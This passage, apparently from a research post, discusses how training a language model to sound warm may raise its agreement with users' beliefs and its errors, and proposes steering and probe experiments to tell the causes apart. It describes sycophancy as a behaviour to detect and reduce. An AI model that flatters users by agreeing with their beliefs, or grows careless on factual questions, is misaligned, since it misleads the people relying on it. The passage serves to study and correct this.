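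The last two would be hard to tell apart from replies alone, because enough training on balanced text might also separate a shared representation. To distinguish them, a developer could steer the trained model along its original warmth direction while holding both flags fixed. If agreement still rises, the later layers still use the old link.

Even a perfect agreement flag would solve only part of the problem, since most of the extra errors in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues didn't depend on the user's beliefs. One possible reason appears in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), which suggests that an empathy probe in Phi-3 may measure a lack of focus on the task. The evidence comes from only 12 replies, but a warmth flag that picked up the same thing could make a model careless even with questions on which the user has no opinion. To detect this, the developer would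 have to test the model on ordinary factual questions with the warmth flag on and off, and compare the results with those of a model fine-tuned on the same conversations in a neutral tone.
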